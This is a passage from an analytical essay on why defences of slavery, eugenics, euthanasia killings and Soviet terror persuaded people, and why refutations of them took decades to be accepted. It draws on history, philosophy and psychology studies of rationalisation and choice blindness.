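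Abolitionists used several of the six moves themselves. British readers in the 1780s could not check what happened on slave ships, so they had to trust the campaigners' drawings and stories. Many campaigners also predicted that free workers would grow sugar more cheaply than slaves, which proved too hopeful. Jamaica's output fell by about half after emancipation. A reader who rejected every argument that relied on distant facts would have rejected abolition too. How writers respond when somebody checks their claims is more revealing. Calhoun went on using the 1840 census after Jarvis had shown that its figures were impossible.

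Abolition also meant certain harm for an uncertain benefit. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, grants that white Southerners were right that it would damage their economy and disrupt their way of life, but thinks they were wrong to believe that these harms could outweigh the wrong of slavery. Calhoun warned in 1837 that ending slavery would drench the country in blood, and the Civil War killed around 700,000 people. In 1858 Lincoln thought that ending slavery peacefully would take at least a hundred years.

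A promise of distant benefits becomes a bad sign when the people who suffer will not share in the benefits and the author names no date or result that would count as failure. A peasant who starved in Ukraine in 1933 would have gained nothing even if communism had succeeded, whereas a slave freed in 1865 benefited personally and at once, whatever happened to the country afterwards. In *A Message to the 21st Century* (1994), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin wrote that such promises lead to a point where "eggs are broken, but the omelette is not in sight". Dewey noted that Stalin's defenders called the purges necessary to keep the socialist regime going, "perhaps even with a certain amount of falsification". They did not say what result would have shown that the purges were unnecessary.

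Accurate criticism of a rival system is almost useless as a sign that an argument is wrong, because abolitionists also criticized a rival system accurately. Fitzhugh's evidence about mines was often as sound as the abolitionists' evidence about plantations. The most a reader can do is look for a third option, which in Fitzhugh's case was to regulate the mines.

Technical difficulty is not a much better sign of error. Jarvis and James McCune Smith corrected the census with arithmetic that many readers must have skipped, but Jarvis could also say in one sentence that a town with no black residents cannot have six insane ones. The doctors Mallet hoped to impress never saw his letter to Fisher, so they could only have asked for a plain version of the argument and noticed whether they got one.

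Harm that someone calls a benefit is sometimes beneficial, as when a parent holds a frightened child still for an injection. In his *Fragment of Notes on Pro-slavery Theology*, Lincoln suggested looking at who makes the decision. He imagined Frederick Ross, a clergyman who had published *Slavery Ordained of God* in 1857, trying to work out whether God wanted his slave to go free. Nobody asks the slave, and Ross thinks it over in the shade, with gloves on his hands, eating bread that the slave is earning in the sun. If he decides for freedom, he will have to earn his own bread. Most parents, by contrast, gain nothing from their child's pain and would take the same medicine themselves. Self-interest doesn't prove a judgment wrong, since a doctor who is paid to operate may be right that the operation is necessary, but it is a good reason to want a second opinion from someone who does not profit.

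Lincoln's other test, whether the slaveholder would accept the same rule if it made him the slave, also distinguishes slavery from abolition, because a rule that nobody may own anybody protects everyone who accepts it. But a consistent fanatic can pass the test. Koestler's Rubashov, who had sacrificed other people to the party, then let it sacrifice him.

Disqualifying the victims' testimony is the best of the six signs, and all five bodies of argument contain some version of it. Aristotle claimed that natural slaves cannot deliberate, which implies that their opinions about slavery hardly matter. Eugenicists did not treat the views of people they called feebleminded as evidence. Under the doctrine of objective guilt, Bukharin's good intentions were no defence. Hoche called his patients mentally dead.

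Abolitionists also sometimes explained away what slaves said. When slaves told visitors that they were content, Douglass explained that they were afraid of spies. But people could test his explanation by talking to slaves where no master could hear, or by seeing what they did when they had a chance to leave. Cartwright's two diagnoses allowed no such test, because working badly and running away were both symptoms. Doctors sometimes have to discount what a patient says, for example when someone with severe psychosis denies being ill, but they can usually point to symptoms other than disagreement with the doctor.

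Abolitionists also used their opponents' testimony. Theodore Weld's *American Slavery As It Is* (1839) quoted hundreds of Southern newspaper notices, including advertisements in which owners identified runaways by their scars and brands.

Appiah proposes three other signs, which apply to practices rather than single arguments: people have already heard the case against the practice; its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of answering on moral grounds; and its supporters avoid learning about the harm. People had heard the case against slavery, but they had also heard one against drinking alcohol. The second sign fits Harper's appeal to human nature but does not fit Stringfellow, Calhoun and Fitzhugh, who argued that slavery was morally good. Avoiding the facts is a better sign. Most people who ate sugar or wore cotton did not think about who had grown it, though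 they could have found out.

First Things' *Moral Blind Spots* replies that Appiah has missed the main difference between slavery and drinking alcohol: slavery denied the human value of a particular group. That description also fits Nazism, but it fits Merleau-Ponty less well, because he counted the victims' suffering and argued that other people's gains might outweigh it. It also gives little help when people disagree about who counts morally, as they do about animals and human fetuses.

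### Can moral feeling correct a bad argument?

Many readers of Binding would have felt horror before they found a mistake in his reasoning. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asks how far people should trust such feelings. He uses "sympathy" to mean any fellow-feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to hurt someone, as distinct from a judgement about what is right. He compares three people whose moral principles he considers bad.

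In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps a slave named Jim run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience troubles him because he thinks he is robbing a woman who never harmed him. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, who calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two men hunting for runaways ask about the man on the raft, Huck can't go through with it. He says the man is white, and thinks himself weak and wicked. Bennett observes that all the reasons in the episode favour turning Jim in, and Huck has no argument for protecting him.

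Himmler felt a similar conflict and followed his principles. His physician, Felix Kersten, reported that he protested against the plan to destroy the Jews, and that Himmler replied that it was "the curse of greatness that it must step over dead bodies". Himmler also suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to a divided mind. Kersten invented some of the stories in his memoirs, so they are weaker evidence than the Posen speech, but in that speech Himmler also treated pity as something a strong man must bear and overcome.

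Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century New England theologian, seems to have felt no conflict. He argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, and that eternal torment is just because any offence against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad. He added that people in heaven would rejoice at the sight of it. Bennett considers this morality worse than Himmler's. Edwards assumed that an offence is worse when its victim is more excellent. By that rule, hurting a slave would matter less than hurting his master if the master were the better man, a conclusion few people would now accept.

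Bennett recommends testing principles against sympathy and being ready to revise them. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and came close to pacifism after what he saw there. But Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principle. He thinks the Allies were right to fight the Second World War despite many ghastly incidents, and that a mother may be wrong to keep her sick child from a doctor because the child screams. Principles are also useful when people are too angry, depressed or mean to feel sympathy.

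But feeling also supported slavery. Huck pities "poor Miss Watson" so much that he almost wishes he were dead, and he is horrified on behalf of a stranger who owns Jim's children. Bennett lists these thoughts among the arguments of conscience, but they clearly express sympathy. Calhoun also appealed to sympathy when he described the old slave nursed among his family. A reader who followed his feelings might have either opposed slavery or defended it.

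Huck's kindness to Jim is not reliable either. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, reconsiders the lessons philosophers draw from the scenes on the raft in light of the novel's closing chapters. In those chapters, Huck goes along with his friend Tom Sawyer's elaborate game, which keeps Jim locked in a hut for about three weeks when the boys could have got him out much sooner.

Philosophers also disagree about whether Huck deserves credit. James Montmarquet argues that he doesn't, because he never believed that he ought to help Jim, while *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck. A reader judging an argument needs to know something different, whether a feeling is evidence. A feeling is better evidence when it comes from learning what happens to people when a principle is applied to them, and when it persists after the reader has considered everyone else involved.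 Huck had lived with both Miss Watson and Jim, but only Jim stood to lose his freedom. Abolitionists published pictures of slave ships and accounts of the suffering below decks to make readers consider the people they had been ignoring.

### How much is a convincing argument worth?

Suppose someone reads an argument for a shocking conclusion and cannot find anything wrong with it. To see how far this should change their mind, imagine 1,000 shocking conclusions, of which 20, or 2 per cent, are true. Clever people have found convincing arguments for 90 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones. That makes 18 convincing arguments for true conclusions and 294 for false ones, so the probability that a conclusion with a convincing argument is true is

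18 / (18 + 294) ≈ 5.8 per cent

These numbers are invented, but they show how a convincing argument can almost triple the probability of a conclusion and still leave it very likely false. The result depends heavily on how often false conclusions have convincing arguments. If 90 per cent of them do too, the argument provides no evidence and the probability stays at 2 per cent. If a reader can expose five in six of the convincing arguments for false conclusions without rejecting any for true ones, the probability rises to 27 per cent.

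In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes the worst case, a reader who cannot tell which arguments are sound. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed cosmic disasters, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other cranks were just as persuasive, though their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology believe.

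Counting how many well-informed people accept an argument can also be misleading. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* quotes a post by the economist Philip Trammell that explains why. People who find the opening steps weak usually stop reading, so the people who know the whole argument are mostly those it convinced. Suppose an argument has five steps and four in five readers accept each one. Only about a third will reach the end, and all of them will be believers. They will also notice that every sceptic rejected a step that most readers accept. A commenter on the post objects that, if this fully explained their belief, one more good counterargument should persuade many of the remaining believers, which seldom happens. Self-interest and loyalty probably keep some of them from changing their minds.

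Caution of this kind can also keep people from giving up a wrong belief. A European in 1600 might have given a 2 per cent chance to the idea that all slavery is wrong. An excellent argument for it would have raised this to about 6 per cent, and he would still have thought slavery acceptable. His starting figure came from the society whose practices were in question. Two centuries later, Calhoun urged the Senate to refuse even to receive petitions against slavery, because the most certain right "may be rendered doubtful, if once admitted to be a subject of controversy". Alexander accepts that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong. Deferring to experts would not have protected a German in 1934 from eugenics either, since most of the country's leading geneticists supported it.

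One solution is to separate what people believe from what they do. If a conclusion has a 5.8 per cent chance of being right, the odds against it are about 16 to 1, so acting on it makes sense only if wrongly refusing to act would be at least 16 times as bad as wrongly acting. If Binding was wrong, his proposal would kill people who should have lived, and nobody could undo it. If he was right, refusing would leave alive patients who, by his own account, did not find their lives unbearable. A 5.8 per cent chance is therefore far too low to justify the killing. It would, however, have been enough to justify a British family in 1791 giving up sugar grown by slaves, because if they were mistaken they would only have gone without sugar in their tea.

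### Are we making a similar mistake now?

Williams argues that modern Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably committing some terrible wrong without realising it. He means a wrong on the scale of victimising a million people a year, with the blame spread widely through society.

His first reason is that almost every earlier society committed moral catastrophes while thinking well of itself. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they owned slaves and crucified people. His second is that a society can go wrong in so many ways. Suppose we are 95 per cent sure that each of 15 practices, such as imprisoning so many people or doing so little for the world's poor, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent, so it is slightly more likely than not that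 at least one of the practices is a catastrophe.

The figure depends on assuming that the 15 judgements are independent. The chance of a catastrophe would be only 5 per cent if they were all right or all wrong together, and 75 per cent if no two could be wrong at once. Williams thinks a 46 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe is too generous to us, because his list is short and some of the possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing the same criminals too harshly and too leniently. But several of his worries depend on a shared question, such as how much people owe to strangers, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. His historical argument is also fairly impressionistic, and he says he is not a historian. Still, even a one-in-five chance of something comparable to slavery would be alarming.

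This does not tell anyone which practice to condemn. If we start with his 5 per cent probability for a single practice and use the same rates of convincing arguments as before, a convincing case against it raises the probability to about 14 per cent. People can reasonably believe that some accepted practice is monstrous while doubting each accusation.

Williams does not think we can avoid every practice that might be wrong, because some of the dangers lie in opposite directions. A country may fight too many foreign wars, or fail to rescue people when it should have. He recommends faster progress in ethics and science, and laws that are easy to change. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. Congress passed it in 1861, but too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even slavery's supporters should have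 opposed it, because they might have been wrong.

Some of Williams's other suggestions are harder to accept. If it would speed up progress, he would consider reducing privacy and shifting medicine towards keeping people productive and away from prolonging the lives of the old and dying or easing their suffering. He proposes nothing like the killing of patients that Hoche defended, but he does use one of the six moves. The old and dying would suffer now so that people could discover, at some unknown date, a wrong that nobody has yet identified. Williams admits that later generations might have to reverse such measures too.

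## Did the arguments persuade people, or excuse what they already wanted?

Finding the mistake in an argument does not tell us whether it persuaded its readers or only gave them an excuse. These two possibilities lead us to expect different things:

| | If the arguments persuaded | If they excused |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote them | People with and without a stake, writing for opponents and the undecided | Mostly people who stood to gain, writing for their own side |
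| Who read them | Many who disagreed | Mostly those who already agreed |
| Who changed position | Readers who met the argument, and again once someone refuted it | Hardly anyone, since believers who lose one reason find another |

### Who wrote in defence of slavery, and for whom?

Southern writers did not expect to convert the North. In 1843 the scholar George Frederick Holmes wrote that nothing said so late was likely to reduce the "wrongheaded fanaticism" of the abolitionists. He hoped instead to do "good service within our borders" (quoted in Faust, *A Southern Stewardship*, 1979).

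Slavery had existed in Virginia for two centuries before Dew defended it, and the defence grew quickly only after Garrison started his newspaper in 1831 and abolitionists began mailing pamphlets south in 1835. This timing is only weak evidence that the arguments were excuses, because people rarely write books defending a practice nobody has attacked. The Southern response to the pamphlets is stronger evidence. A mob in Charleston burned sacks of them, and several states made it a crime to circulate antislavery writing. This suggests that slaveholders weren't confident of winning the argument, though they also feared that the pamphlets would start a rebellion.

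A vote in Virginia's legislature in January 1832 is close to a test of this question, because the delegates had all heard the same two weeks of speeches. They rejected a motion in favour of abolition by 73 votes to 58. Most delegates from west of the Blue Ridge mountains, where few slaves lived, supported the motion, and most from the east, where planters owned many, opposed it. Dew published his review months later, so it cannot have affected the vote. The westerners also had their own interest in the outcome, since they resented the eastern planters' power in the legislature.

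Slaveholding also predicted whether and when states seceded. Slaves made up 47 per cent of the population in the seven states that seceded before the Civil War began, 29 per cent in the four that seceded afterwards, and 14 per cent in the four slave states that stayed in the Union. Some people had other reasons for wanting to secede, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence that the arguments for slavery were most convincing where people owned the most slaves.

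The excuse theory explains the proslavery writers less well. Faust found that most of them were not among the largest slaveholders. They were professors, ministers and journalists who felt that the South had little use for them. The novelist William Gilmore Simms, the son of a bankrupt Irish immigrant, compared intellectual work in the South to "drawing water in a sieve". Many of these writers knew one another. Hammond, for example, was close to Simms, Harper and the physician Josiah Nott. By defending slavery, they could show the South that it needed thinkers. Their theory also ranked people by intelligence, which put slaves at the bottom and men like themselves at the top. Nathaniel Beverley Tucker, who taught at the College of William and Mary with Dew, thought it remarkable that "my ambition and my convictions coincide".

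So a writer could have a strong interest in the conclusion without owning a large plantation. Faust thinks everyone adopts beliefs partly because they meet emotional and social needs, and she does not accuse these men of lying. Slaveholders' private papers show little guilt, so she doubts some historians' older explanation that they wrote to soothe it. She also doubts that they wrote to win over white Southerners who owned no slaves, as other historians thought, because open class resentment was rare.

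The lack of guilt in planters' diaries counts against the theory that the arguments were excuses, because a person with a clear conscience doesn't need an excuse. But a planter writing in 1850 had been hearing for nearly twenty years that slavery was good for everyone. He may never have felt guilty, or the arguments may have eased his guilt, and we can't tell which from his diary alone.

### Supporters with little to gain

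Slavery also had defenders in places without slaves. Faust cites a 1975 dissertation by the historian Larry Tise, who listed 275 defenders from both North and South between 1701 and 1865. In his later book *Proslavery*, Tise traced much of the ideology to conservative New England and argued that ministers who moved south took it with them. A Connecticut minister who defended slavery did not profit from cotton himself, but he might have cotton merchants in his congregation and Southerners in his denomination. The Methodists and Baptists both split over slavery in the 1840s. Many of these ministers already believed that God had arranged society in ranks, so defending slavery required little change in their views.

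Nehemiah Adams, a Boston minister, did change his mind. He had opposed the spread of slavery, but after three months in the South in 1854 he wrote a book defending much of what he had seen there. The visit apparently persuaded him more than any treatise had, though he saw mostly what slaveholders were willing to show a guest.

Conversions in the other direction are better evidence that moral arguments can persuade, because some of them cost the converts money. James Birney, a former Alabama planter, freed his slaves in 1834 after Theodore Weld and others had argued with him about slavery. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the modern example of the philosopher Peter Singer, who has convinced some readers that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity, though few of them can have wanted to believe it.

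Self-interest explains the views of left-wing eugenicists less easily than those of slaveholders. Haldane had no wish to protect the rich, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller, a communist sympathiser working in Moscow, took a risk when he wrote to Stalin in 1936 to recommend a eugenic programme. He had to leave the country the next year. But eugenics offered these men something that Faust's Southerners would have recognised, since it treated intelligence as the most valuable human trait and gave scientists a large part in planning society.

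Western communists often had even less to gain, and some lost jobs and friends. But it is unclear how far arguments persuaded them. In *The God That Failed* (1949), Koestler wrote that nobody acquires a faith by reasoning, and that reason can defend it only afterwards. He had left the party by then, so he may have underrated the reasons he once had. Lukács, at least, joined the party before he wrote his defence of its methods.

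Legislators often cited experts when they passed eugenic laws, but they had usually picked the experts. The chairman of the House immigration committee already favoured restriction when he appointed Laughlin as its eugenics adviser. Congress had imposed a literacy test on immigrants in 1917, three years before Laughlin first testified, and it set the first national quotas in 1921, a year before he presented his figures on crime. His evidence may have helped make the 1924 quotas stricter, but it did not create the demand for quotas.

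Denmark is a better case for persuasion. Karl Steincke, a Social Democrat, recommended eugenics in a 1920 book on welfare reform. As minister of justice he appointed a commission of experts in 1924, and parliament passed a sterilisation law in 1929. The commission hardly persuaded Steincke, since he already favoured the policy. But he had no institution to protect and no inmates to discharge when he first took up the idea, and he seems to have believed what the biologists of his day said.

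### Are trained thinkers better at fooling themselves?

Many able people produced these arguments, which may still have been mostly excuses. Schwitzgebel and Ellis think ability may contribute to rationalisation. In a blog post written with Schwitzgebel, Ellis (2018) compares rationalisation to crime, which requires a motive and an opportunity. Moral questions provide the motive because people care about the answers, and the opportunity because people can rarely check them. People's preferences can also influence which analogies they consider fair, which authorities they trust and which objections they dismiss as quibbles.

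Small biases add up, even when no single step looks unreasonable. Suppose someone starts with even odds on a conclusion and makes ten judgements on evidence that favours neither side. If wishful thinking raises the odds by a fifth each time, they end up at 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 to 1, and are 86 per cent sure of something for which there was no evidence.

A trained philosopher knows more theories than most people and can find a respectable reason for almost anything. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine an ethicist who wants to steal a library book and has half a dozen ethical theories with which to justify it. Their historical example is Kant. As they read him, he argued that women and servants should not vote and that the law did not protect children born outside marriage from being killed. They suspect that he shared the prejudices of his time and found arguments to fit them, though they admit they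 can only guess at his motives.

Their own studies support a weaker claim, that philosophical training does not seem to protect people from rationalising but does not clearly make them worse. If ethicists were unusually good at rationalising, their stated principles should match their behaviour more closely than other people's do, because they would adjust the principles to fit the behaviour. Schwitzgebel and a colleague compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields, and found about the same loose match in all three groups. In other experiments, the order in which philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas affected their verdicts as much as it affected other people's, and the philosophers then endorsed general principles that fitted those verdicts.

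Schwitzgebel and Ellis also point out that rationalisation makes criticism less useful. If people's stated reasons are not why they hold a belief, refuting those reasons leaves the belief intact, and they look for new ones. The two describe a 2002 experiment in which volunteers assessed college applicants. If a black applicant had excellent school grades but poor exam scores, the more prejudiced volunteers tended to rate the scores as more important, and they did the reverse if the grades were weak. Similarly, if the census's insanity figures had been the real reason defenders of slavery opposed emancipation, they should have reconsidered it when Jarvis corrected the census, but they did not.

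### Does skill with numbers increase bias?

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more leniently when it favours what one wants to believe. The best-known experiment on whether ability makes it worse appears in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Kahan, Dawson and colleagues asked 1,111 American adults to read a small table of invented results, which concerned a skin cream for some participants and a ban on carrying concealed handguns for others.

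*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people notice that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and 84 per cent of those without it, so the cities with gun control did better. The experimenters could reverse the correct answer by swapping the labels.

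Kahan and colleagues asked people to interpret a table of figures. When the table was about skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than others. When it was about guns, Democrats and Republicans drew different conclusions from the same figures, and the gap was widest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who were good with numbers checked the arithmetic carefully only when they disliked the easy answer.

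This finding became famous but has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent team that reproduced it, six that did not and three with mixed results. The original researchers had blamed some of the failures on small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a representative American panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They published their plan in advance and covered five topics, including guns, immigration and taxes.

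Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numerate people did better than others by almost exactly the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. On guns, the topic of the original experiment, the bias was concentrated among the less numerate. In a Swedish experiment with about 1,200 people (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021, *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*), numerate people were less biased than others about refugees and crime, but more biased about gender quotas.

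The bias therefore looks real, but there is little support for the idea that clever people suffer from it most. Schwitzgebel and Ellis relied partly on Kahan's earlier work for that idea, so their case is weaker than it was in 2016. These experiments have limited bearing on moral philosophy, though, because a table has a correct answer that someone who can divide will tend to find, and Harper's claims about the order of nature could not be settled that way.

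### Can people come to believe their own excuses?

A group at Lund University in Sweden found a way to make people defend moral views they had never expressed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a clipboard. One was about whether governments should monitor email to fight crime. Some of the statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when participants turned the page and exposed versions with the opposite meaning. The experimenters then asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three now expressed the opposite of the participant's original view.

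Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who did not know which answers had changed judged that 53 per cent of participants clearly argued for the opposite of their original view. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. Even when participants had chosen the end of the scale, almost a third of the reversals went unnoticed.

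In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested whether the new opinions lasted. They used a tablet to move people's answers on education and the environment across the scale, then asked half the participants only to confirm each answer and the other half to explain it as well. Participants corrected about half the changes. A week later, opinions in both groups had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had explained the answers. The experiment had 140 participants, and a second one with 232 gave the same result.

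If this is right, an argument can both excuse and persuade, because someone who makes up an excuse may come to believe it. A few minutes of explaining changed opinions for at least a week, and a Southern professor who spent years defending slavery to the sons of slaveholders had far more time to convince himself.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the Swedish experiment in Argentina just before a presidential election, secretly reversing some of the answers given by 56 people face to face and 3,106 online. Participants missed more than half the reversals, much as in Sweden. But when the experimenters told them that their answers put them closer to the rival candidate, none of the 56 changed their vote, and online hardly more people switched than in a control group. Participants also felt less confident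 about the reversed answers, even when they had not objected to them. People's opinions on a single policy may be much easier to shift than their political loyalties.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether participants in such experiments are really fooled. Psychologists in Tübingen showed 64 people pairs of pictures, asked which was more beautiful, and sometimes presented the rejected picture as the chosen one. Participants' pupils widened after a swap whether or not they mentioned it, which suggests that many noticed and kept quiet. Choosing a picture is not much like holding a moral view, and some comparisons used very small groups. But some of the people in the Swedish park may also have kept quiet to be polite. Politeness would not easily explain why opinions were still different a week later, unless participants remembered what they had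 said and wanted to seem consistent.

### How an excuse can change what people do

Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that even people who badly want to believe something may give it up if they cannot find a minimally plausible reason for it. An argument can therefore matter a great deal even if it does not create the desire it justifies. It can remove a scruple, win over undecided people, or let officials act together.

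The arguments persuaded Western defenders of Soviet terror to accept violence they did not want. They wanted socialism, and most would have been horrified if asked to support executions for their own sake. The claim that the executions were historically necessary let them keep the hope they already had. When Koestler saw starving families beside his train, his companions told him the families were rich peasants, which made it possible for him to stay in the party.

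White Southerners without slaves were the obvious people to recruit, and they made up about three-quarters of white families in the slave states. In 1860 the journalist James De Bow wrote a pamphlet on their interest in slavery. Faust mentions that De Bow used Hammond as proof that a man of ordinary birth could rise in the South, although Hammond had acquired his plantation by marrying an heiress. Faust may be right that open resentment was rare, but De Bow evidently thought these readers were worth trying to persuade. It is not known how many he convinced, and most already had their own reasons to support slavery, including a fear of competing with freed slaves for work.

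In Virginia, the eugenic argument gave legal protection to a practice that had already begun. Albert Priddy, who ran the colony where Carrie Buck lived, had been sterilising women for years before the state passed its sterilisation law in 1924. In 1917 the husband of one of them sued him. Priddy won, but the judge warned him not to continue without clearer legal authority, and he then campaigned for a law. He already believed sterilisation was right, but he needed judges and legislators to accept the eugenic case so that he could operate without being sued. After Holmes accepted it in 1927, officials in other states could rely on the same opinion, whatever they privately thought of the biology.

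Killing German patients required even more cooperation, from doctors, registrars, bus drivers and prosecutors. In April 1941 the ministry of justice summoned the country's senior judges and prosecutors to Berlin, where organisers of T-4 told them about the programme. None of them objected, and each could see that his colleagues weren't objecting either. Some may have agreed with Binding and others were probably afraid, but all of them could cite the doctrine that Hitler's will was law as a respectable reason to do nothing.

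This account fits eugenics less well outside the institutions. Governments had wanted to spend less on asylums long before anyone proposed sterilising the inmates, but a taxpayer who complained about the cost in 1870 had no reason to ask for sterilisation until someone convinced him that the inmates' condition was hereditary.

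## Were the refutations late, or were they ignored?

A bad argument can last for generations because nobody has found the mistake, or because somebody has found it and few people care. One way to tell these apart is to measure two delays. The delay to refutation runs from a doctrine's influential statement to the first sound published reply. The delay to acceptance runs from that reply to the doctrine's loss of standing among educated people.

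| Doctrine | Influential statement | First sound reply | Loss of standing | Delay to refutation | Delay to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are slaves by nature | Aristotle, about 330 BC | Las Casas, 1550 | 1860s | about 1,880 years | about 310 years |
| Black people are naturally inferior | Hume, 1753 | Beattie, 1770 | about 1950 | 17 years | about 180 years |
| Human races had separate origins | Morton, 1844 | Bachman, 1850 | 1870s | 6 years | about 25 years |
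| Human races are permanently unequal | Gobineau, 1853 | Firmin, 1885 | about 1950 | 32 years | about 65 years |
| Freedom makes black people insane | Census of 1840, printed in 1841 | Jarvis, 1844 | after 1900 | 3 years | 60 years or more |
| Feeblemindedness is a single recessive trait | Goddard, 1910 | Heron, 1913 | about 1940 | 3 years | about 25 years |
| Doctors may kill patients whose lives have no value | Binding and Hoche, 1920 | Meltzer, 1925 | 1945–47 | 5 years | about 20 years |
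| Nobody is starving in the Soviet Union | Duranty, March 1933 | Jones, May 1933 | late 1980s | 6 weeks | about 55 years |
| A future free society justifies terror | Trotsky, June 1938 | Dewey, August 1938 | 1970s | 2 months | about 35 years |

Most of these doctrines received a good reply within a few years but remained in circulation for decades afterward. In eight of the nine cases, the reply took longer to be accepted than it had taken to appear, and in seven of those it took at least four times as long.

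Natural slavery is the exception only if Las Casas gave the first sound reply. He read it aloud to the council at Valladolid, and nobody printed it in full until the 1970s. But Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, had preached in about AD 380 that nobody can own human beings, because God made them free. Gregory argued from scripture and did not mention Aristotle. If his sermon counts as a reply, the refutation came only about 700 years after Aristotle, acceptance took nearly 1,500 years more, and natural slavery is no longer an exception.

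Other overlooked replies would also strengthen the pattern, since an earlier reply means that a doctrine was refuted sooner and lasted longer afterward. The German linguist August Pott published a book-length criticism of Gobineau in 1856. If Pott's criticism was sound, Gobineau's doctrine was refuted within three years but lasted more than ninety years after that.

The dates when these theories lost standing are rougher. Library of Virginia's *Slavery, Madness and the 1840 Census* (2020) notes that theories linking freedom to insanity circulated into the twentieth century, long after slavery ended. Paul (2001), a political scientist, warns historians in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* about "optional stopping", or choosing the end of a period after seeing which date suits the theory. On one common account, eugenics as a whole was in decline by the mid-1930s,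 but Paul thinks it was definitely in disrepute only by the mid-1970s. Heron's criticism had been in print for about 20 years by the first date and about 60 by the second, so on either date it took much longer to prevail than it had taken to appear.

The historian Nils Roll-Hansen suggests that such delays can be innocent, because scientists may need years to work out what a discovery implies. This probably accounts for some of the delay, but it does not explain why Punnett and Fisher, who understood the genetics as well as anyone at the time, remained eugenicists.

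### The cost of checking

Calhoun told the British minister in a few sentences that freedom had ruined the minds of black Americans. To answer him, the committee of the American Statistical Association compared the number of insane, deaf and blind black people with the black population of every city, town and county in the country. Members of the Massachusetts Medical Society questioned almost every householder whose family was listed in the census as including a black person with one of these conditions. Nearly all replied that there was no such person, and most said there was a white one whom the census marshals had failed to report.

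The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini suggested half-jokingly in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. At that rate, a critic needs two working weeks to refute what a writer claims in a day, and the claims circulate in the meantime. Jarvis complained in his 1844 article that "throughout the civilized world, the statement has gone forth" that slavery was ten times better for mental health than freedom. The American Psychiatric Association Foundation's *Insanity Among the Coloured Population of the Free States (1844)* reproduces the passage.

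Critics are also judged more harshly for their mistakes than the people they criticize. William Weaver, reviewing the census for Calhoun, found a few misreadings by Jarvis, and the *Charleston Mercury* announced that Weaver had "utterly demolished" the critics. Other Southern newspapers reprinted his report. Yet the census he was defending gave the number of American miners as 15,210 in one volume and 47,558 in another.

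Some mistakes are easy to find but still go uncorrected for years. In 1929 Charles Davenport and a colleague published a study of Jamaicans in which they claimed that people of mixed race varied more in their physical traits than either black or white people. Davenport took this as a sign that racial mixture produced disharmonious bodies. But he had compared standard deviations, which tend to be larger when the average is larger. Allen recounts that the anthropologist Wilson Wallis divided each standard deviation by its average and found that people of mixed race varied less than either group on all but a few traits. The calculation took little more than division, but Wallis published it nine years after the study.

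### Who answered, and who kept the records

James McCune Smith qualified as a doctor in Glasgow because American medical colleges would not admit him. He addressed the Senate on behalf of "free colored citizens" who, according to Calhoun's theory, were unfit for freedom. Firmin faced a similar difficulty in Paris. Josiah Nott helped bring Gobineau's book to American readers in English within three years, but Firmin's was not translated into English until 2000. In Nazi Germany the exclusion was explicit. In 1933 Haldane warned students in London that the Nazi intellectuals he had met considered discussion with "non-Aryans" a waste of time.

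But better-placed critics did not succeed with the census either. John Quincy Adams, a former president, told the House of Representatives that the census's errors had brought the country close to war with Britain and Mexico. Calhoun, though, was checking his own department's figures, and in July 1844 he hired Weaver for three months to investigate Weaver's own work. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Superintendent of the Census William Augustus Weaver*, Weaver had designed the form whose crowded columns caused many of the mistakes.

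Congress moved the next census to the new Department of the Interior and asked Jarvis and another statistician, Lemuel Shattuck, for advice. Shattuck persuaded Congress to record the name of every free person, not only the head of each household. He also wanted to record the names of slaves, but Southern legislators blocked this.

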